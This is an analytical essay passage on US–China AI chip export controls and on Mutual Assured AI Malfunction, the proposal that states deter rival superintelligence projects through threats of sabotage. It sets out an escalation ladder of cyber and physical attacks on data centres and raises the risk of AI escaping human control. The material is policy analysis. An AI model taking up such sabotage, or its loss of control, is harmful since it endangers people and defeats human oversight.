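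Ten months later American policy moved the other way. Chinese developers had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, which the rules on physical exports didn't prevent. An interim rule of 16 November 2026 was meant to end this (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*). The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that the chips will be sent on to China.

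The Chinese foreign ministry called this "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and promised "necessary measures". The rule isn't coercion of China in George's sense, because it contains no demand that China could meet. The charge fits the five other countries somewhat better, since companies there may be able to keep their supply by showing that they don't pass chips on. But the ministry also complained that the rule ran counter to understandings between the two governments, and that complaint matters more for George's theory. If Beijing believes that it kept to the truce and got new restrictions anyway, it has less reason to make concessions next time. American officials could answer that the truce never promised an end to chip controls, and clear settlement terms should prevent that kind of dispute.

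Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the rule came out. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm, hour-long meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The truce survived, though the extension the two governments had agreed to in September lasts only until 10 January 2027 (Rao, 2026, *Washington and Beijing extend trade truce despite simmering tensions*).

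### Deny China compute, or keep it dependent?

American policy has shifted back and forth partly because Americans disagree about what the chips are for. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes two camps. One includes the AI company Anthropic and many China hawks. They expect AI systems to begin building their own successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and think the United States has only a short time to use its lead in compute. They also argue that it can risk slowing its own AI development for safety only if China slows down too.

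The other camp, which includes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects AI self-improvement to be a more ordinary step. It argues that tighter controls push China towards making its own chips, while sales keep it dependent on American ones. Lutnick put the case crudely in July 2025, when he said he wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", as quoted by Fortune.

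Rhodium projected what each policy would do to the compute gap, meaning the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms. In the first scenario Trump makes deals, and Chinese firms rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. In the second, Washington enforces its limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium treats closing the back doors, smuggling and unregulated renting, as necessary for either policy to be coherent. The results for 2030 depend heavily on how well China's own chip production goes:

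| Projected gap in 2030 | China's production grows slowly | China's production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals and rented access | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

In 2027 the gap peaks at 7 times under the first policy and reaches 12 times under the second. These projections depend on assumptions, and Rhodium thinks a muddle between the two policies is more likely than either.

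Each column of the table holds China's production fixed, and strict controls look better in both. Huang's camp disputes that assumption. If they are right that strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly, the fair comparison is between the bottom right and top left of the table, which both show a fivefold gap. Strict controls would then give the United States a bigger lead around 2027 but not by 2030. That temporary lead would matter a great deal if self-improving AI arrives while it lasts, and much less otherwise.

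It is hard to tell whether export controls pushed China toward self-reliance or whether it would have pursued this anyway. Estevez said in 2022 that China was already investing heavily in its own chips, and that Washington had restricted parts for chipmaking tools to slow this down. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (September 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, which also needs investment at home.

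Advocates of denial can point to the direct effect of sales. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* notes that H200 exports give China high-end chips it wouldn't otherwise have, and so help it build better models. Leaks have also weakened the controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, calculate that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, which is more power than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Both camps can use this figure, because it suggests that well-enforced denial is still untested but also that denial is hard to enforce. It also shows that Chinese firms still badly want American chips.

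That demand is the best evidence for the dependence camp, but it does not show that Beijing would make concessions to get chips. The 2025 bargain is the only clear case in which it did, and the chips helped only to restore rare earth supplies that China had itself cut off. Rhodium finds that Beijing is trying to do without American chips to become self-reliant, as a government would if it feared this kind of leverage. American chips also do not guarantee American influence elsewhere. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the same chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread.

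### Why the same chips can't fully serve both aims

A seller that wants leverage has to deliver enough chips that a cutoff would hurt the buyer, but every chip adds to the capability that denial is supposed to prevent. In the dam example, the downstream country could sell turbines to its neighbour so that it could later threaten to stop, but the sales would help build the dam.

Under a policy of denial, China loses the chips whatever it does, so the United States can no longer threaten to withhold them. Washington could regain some leverage by offering to resume sales, but it would then have to keep that promise and let China's compute grow. If US officials believe that a large lead is vital to national security, Beijing has good reason to doubt that they would keep it.

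Selling China only older chips is a compromise between denial and coercion, but it doesn't remove the conflict between them. Lutnick dismissed the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, and China would hardly make a large concession to keep access to it. Selling a better chip would give the United States more leverage but do more damage to denial.

Chips also last for years. Suppose Chinese firms buy 100,000 a year and each works for five years, so that eventually 500,000 are running. If sales stop, 400,000 are still running after one year and 300,000 after two. If the firms had rented them from American cloud companies instead, Washington could cut off access to all 500,000 in a day. Renting therefore preserves more leverage for the same amount of compute, which is the most sensible part of Rhodium's first scenario. It doesn't remove the conflict, because a model trained on rented chips keeps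 working after the rental ends.

### The oil embargo of 1941

George's closest case to a supply cutoff is the American oil embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor. In July 1941 Japan, which had been at war in China for four years, moved troops into southern Indochina. President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, so Japan needed official permission to pay for oil. He seems to have intended to let some oil through, but when he learned that Dean Acheson had stopped the shipments by refusing permission, he did not overrule him. Britain and the Dutch government in exile took similar steps, and Japan lost about nine-tenths of its imported oil.

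The demand grew as well. Washington had first wanted to stop further Japanese expansion, but by November it wanted Japan out of China and Indochina. That month Japan offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil, and the United States refused. The embargo was now a tacit ultimatum, with a deadline that depended on Japan's oil stocks and that nobody in Washington had chosen. Japan had oil for perhaps two years, less in a major war, and its navy would grow weaker every month. Japan's leaders decided to seize the oil they needed from the Dutch East Indies while they still could, and attacked the American fleet to protect the operation.

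China's position differs in several ways:

- The United States attached no demand to the 2022 controls, so they don't require China to submit publicly or give up territory.
- Ships burn oil, but chips keep working. A cutoff slows the growth of China's compute and leaves most of what it already has.
- Japan could hope to capture oil wells. An army that captured Taiwan's chip factories would probably not be able to run them for long without foreign equipment, materials and engineers.
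- Japan had no comparable hold over the American economy. China has rare earths, and in 2025 it used them to win concessions without a war.

The way Washington made the policy more closely resembles 1941, when officials turned a partial restriction into a total one. According to Rhodium, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the Commerce Department's rule of November 2026, days before Trump left to meet Xi. In both cases the target had to guess whose policy it was facing.

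China's position would resemble Japan's much more closely if its leaders came to share the hawks' view that self-improving AI will soon give the frontrunner a decisive lead. They would then see a widening compute gap as Japan's navy saw its shrinking oil reserve, and waiting would seem more dangerous than acting. They couldn't capture the lead as Japan captured oil fields, but they could try to sabotage the frontrunner's AI development.

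## Threats to stop rival AI projects by sabotage or force

The well-known paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace between AI powers. It describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or *MAIM*, in which any state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

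### How MAIM works

A state that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons that overwhelm everyone else's, and perhaps ways to find nuclear submarines or stop missiles. If it lost control of its AI, other countries would be in danger too. Either way, its rivals would fear for their survival, and "Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that they would act to stop the project before it finishes.

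In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang worry most about an *intelligence recursion*, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out on their own. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system that does research, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

The possible attacks form a ladder:

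- espionage
- covert sabotage, by hackers or insiders
- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply
- physical attacks on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. To keep the standoff stable, it proposes that states tell each other how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. It also proposes that governments build data centres far from cities, keep AI chips away from terrorists and agree not to fortify their projects. Inspections would help states tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. The standoff is meant to last only until states have a better way to verify each other's restraint.

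### Deterrence or compellence?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as deterrence, which is correct if nobody has yet started the AI project that the threat targets. Suppose China warns that it will sabotage any American attempt at fully automated AI research. If no American company has tried this, Washington can comply by leaving things as they are. Once the research is under way, the same threat becomes a demand to stop, which is coercive diplomacy. Other parts of MAIM differ from both cases. The classification below applies George's and Schelling's terms and does not come from Hendrycks and colleagues.

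| Action under MAIM | Strategy |
|---|---|
| Warning a rival not to begin a recursion | Deterrence |
| Demanding that a rival halt one | Coercive diplomacy |
| Using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections | Compellence |
| Secretly spoiling a rival's training run | Pure denial |

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of the proposal in a way that moves it closer to coercion. If a rival races ahead anyway, they want other states to show their discomfort by applying increasing pressure, which resembles George's gradual turning of the screw. They also argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. That may be true of deterrence, but a government can't negotiate an end to attacks without knowing who is attacking.

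In practice the line between deterrence and coercion will be hard to find, because AI development has no clear starting point like the first day of digging for a dam. AI agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think this may be an early stage of self-reinforcing progress. Suppose a company automates 60 percent of its research this year, 80 percent next year and 95 percent the year after. A Chinese warning against reaching 100 percent would in principle be deterrence. But if Chinese intelligence can't tell 95 percent from 100, Beijing has to object earlier and demand that the company stop something it is already doing, which is coercion.

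A demand to stop an AI project is ambiguous. A company that halts a training run still has its chips, researchers and latest model. If the rival also wants the model deleted, it is asking the company to undo something, which George thought was harder to achieve than getting an opponent to stop.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. Levy predicted this disagreement when he doubted that "defensive" was a useful label, since each side will apply it to itself.

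### Is losing the project punishment enough?

Rehman and colleagues also objected that halting a project costs a state about as much as having it sabotaged, since it loses the project either way. None of these authors uses the earlier inequality for coercion, but it shows how serious this is. For a target that trusts that stopping will end the threat, the condition for giving way reduces to

*c* − *b* < *pD*

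If the only punishment is losing the project, the punishment *D* equals what the target loses by stopping, *c*. Without an inducement, the condition for complying becomes *c* < *pc*, which is never true because the chance of punishment, *p*, can't exceed 1. The target therefore does at least as well by continuing the project.

Suppose instead that the target would lose 10 by stopping and 15 if sabotaged, because sabotage also wastes money already spent. The target then stops if it puts the chance of sabotage above two-thirds. If the rival offers to halt its own project too, and the target values that at 4, the threshold falls to 40 percent.

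Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend time and money on protection and might choose less dangerous research methods. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that a state expecting such a strong response would race regardless of the consequences. The highest steps on the escalation ladder could certainly make the punishment larger, but only by threatening a wider war.

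In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney expects Washington to escalate if China attacks American projects while racing ahead with its own. He thinks an offer of a joint slowdown would be easier for Washington to accept.

Assurance is harder to provide, because a state can't easily bind itself before it becomes dominant. Hendrycks and Khoja say that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Delaney suggests that developers could build their AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit.

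### Seeing the project and drawing the line

A state has to recognise a dangerous project before it can threaten to stop it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. CNAS (2026) raises the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, will emerge gradually and out of sight. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this difficulty of detection its central objection to MAIM.

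Delaney thinks that Chinese agents could probably follow what American companies are doing, but that it is much harder to predict what an unprecedented technology will lead to.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they propose would improve it. This is a good argument for inspections, but it doesn't show that threats would work before inspections begin, when a government might attack an ordinary data centre by mistake.

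Even if states could see everything their rivals were doing, they would still have to decide where to set the *red line*, the limit that triggers punishment when crossed. Delaney warns of "salami-slicing", in which a country expands its computing capacity and training runs so gradually that no single step seems worth a crisis. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a recursion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, might take only days or weeks, so rivals would notice it too late.

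Hendrycks and Khoja think most forecasts put the interval between recursion and superintelligence at months to years. They also say a vague red line can still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, without saying how severe, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Talks could clarify the line, and early sabotage would show rivals that they had crossed it.

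The power grid is a weak comparison, though, because a government loses almost nothing by staying well away from an attack on the American grid, while an AI company that stays well away from an unclear limit on automation gives up a commercial lead. Vagueness also suits deterrence better than coercive diplomacy, because a government told to stop needs to know how much it must stop to satisfy its opponent.

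### Data centres in war

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI projects are easy to sabotage because companies' security is weak and frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily. States have since attacked data centres in two wars, but not to stop the development of superintelligence.

On 1 March 2026, soon after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. But Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it handled work for the American military, Tom's Hardware reported.

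Banking and payment services failed across the region. In September Amazon said it could not restore data kept at two of the sites and nowhere else, but that most customers had resumed work elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* quotes this statement and describes a larger campaign that began in October.

After Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, Ukrainian drones hit three sites belonging to Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, in four days. They then struck an AI centre owned by Sberbank, the country's biggest bank, and another data centre serving a social network. The Yandex sites housed all three of the company's working supercomputers. According to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, Yandex hasn't said whether the machines survived. Sanctions make their American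 chips hard to replace. Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026) reported that most experts expected repairs to take months or years.

These attacks support the claim that data centres are vulnerable. Yandex had rehearsed losing one data centre, but it lost three. Ukraine also bombed the AI facilities of a nuclear power without provoking a nuclear response. But the two countries had been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years, so attacking a new kind of target was a relatively small escalation. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre in peacetime would be a much larger one.

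The Ukrainian campaign is less informative about coercion, because Ukraine presented the strikes as a response to Russian ones and apparently demanded nothing in return for stopping. Iran has come closer to using such attacks as a threat. In October its security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. The Emirates was reportedly already reviewing its plans for Stargate, a huge AI campus that Iran had threatened by name.

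Within weeks of the Ukrainian drone strikes, a Russian ministry recommended building data centres underground and defending existing ones against drones, according to Heins's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026). The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026) reported that some firms looked for capacity abroad.

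### When projects are hardened

Hardening data centres against attack is a problem for MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, calls for governments to agree not to fortify AI projects, and Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival as belligerent if it hardened its project while rejecting talks and inspections. But a government that has watched the war in Russia has an ordinary reason to protect its data centres, so hardening is now weaker evidence of a bid for dominance than it was in 2025.

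Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that fortification would work. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars, yet insiders and hackers could still get in.

Better computer security is a more awkward problem, because the same authors recommend it to keep terrorists from stealing powerful models, and the protections that stop a thief may also stop a foreign saboteur. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that supporters of MAIM might adopt, but that would also leave projects more exposed to thieves. If companies refuse to accept that risk and their defences hold, a rival will have to either launch a missile strike or do nothing.

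Delaney tries to estimate how such a confrontation would go, and gives a probability for each of three steps:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence: 70 percent.
- China then attacks American projects and delays them by at least six months: 60 percent.
- The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war: 60 percent.

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. By his own definitions, though, the delay happens at the second step, so the chance of a delay is 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down. That leaves about a 17 percent chance that China attacks successfully and the United States doesn't back down. The numbers are one analyst's judgment, but this outcome should be the main concern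 of a theory of coercive diplomacy.

Some critics doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage through AI. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether either could get far enough ahead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which AI does AI research, could turn a small lead into a very large one. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If Beijing believed its nuclear forces would be safe, it would have less reason to attack.

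### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), the standoff in which nuclear powers hold back because each could retaliate after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains in a formal model why the AI race lacks this restraint. In the nuclear case, striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

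Here *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the loss from the attempt itself. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must be worth about 12 to justify a strike with a 90 percent chance of working, and 910 to justify one with a 10 percent chance. Weapons that can survive an attack make waiting safe because they lower *π*.

In the model of the AI race, the first state to get controllable AGI dominates the other, which can no longer retaliate. If the winner loses control of its AI, the state that held back suffers the catastrophe too. Fear of disaster therefore gives neither state much reason to stop racing.

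MAIM is meant to punish a rival before the race is over. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it relies on preemption, unlike MAD, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They consider it unfair to judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. But the difference affects the stability of the standoff. A government can wait under MAD and still retaliate, but under MAIM it may lose its only chance to act if it waits too long, so a doubtful warning is more likely to trigger an attack.

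A RAND model gives MAIM mixed support. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. This fits the claim that states will turn to sabotage by default, but it doesn't show that sabotage is stabilising. Adding decisive new weapons or preemptive strikes to the game makes the rivalry more dangerous, while adding the shared risks of advanced AI can make cooperation possible.

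The target could make its own threats. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) recounts a 2022 suggestion by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its AI infrastructure. If China threatens to sabotage a recursion and the United States threatens to punish sabotage, each is trying to deter the other, and who gives way may depend on the asymmetry of motivation.

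Others at RAND would rely less on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever a rival's AI can do, without trying to win or slow the race. Such preparation could reduce the fear that drives preemption, but it would help little if an AI escaped human control.

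### Force behind a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to dangerous AI development because they think states would break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed a treaty backed by such a threat. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs because he expected superintelligence to kill everyone. He wanted governments to track AI chips and be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country outside the agreement. He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

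Many readers took Yudkowsky's proposal as a call for violence. He later explained that he meant states enforcing a treaty, not private attacks, and that he was not proposing a nuclear first strike. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force and that an honest advocate should say so.

MIRI's researchers published a draft agreement in 2025 that would cap the computing power used in training and require monitoring of large groups of AI chips. If there were credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage or destroy the equipment involved. Except in emergencies, they would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacking state would have to announce what would end its attack, and could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government.

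These provisions resemble George's advice, though the draft isn't presented as an application of his work. The demand is limited, the settlement terms are public, and the target has some assurance against further demands. The treaty also offers an inducement, because every member gives up the race together, whereas MAIM provides one only if rivals negotiate it.

These advantages are greatest among signatories. They have accepted the limit in advance and know where it lies, and inspectors can confirm that they are complying. A threat to punish violations is then mostly deterrence. It becomes coercive diplomacy if a signatory is caught cheating and the threat is used to make it stop.

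If a state that never signed the treaty already has a large AI programme, the members are demanding that it give up something lawful and valuable under rules that other governments wrote. A treaty doesn't normally bind a state that hasn't joined it, and the UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The members could argue that superintelligence built in any country would threaten people everywhere, but they would be stretching self-defence to cover a danger that the target may not believe in. A country that is behind in AI might also suspect the leading countries of using safety as an excuse to protect their lead.

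The danger is greatest if the state that refuses has nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, but they think either might take the risk if it expected the rival to gain a decisive advantage, as Kennedy did over Cuba. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the stronger belief that an unchecked training run could be worse than a nuclear war. Leaders who shared that belief would have a reason to sign, but others would see foreign bombers coming for a commercial data centre and would probably respond as they would to any other attack on their country.
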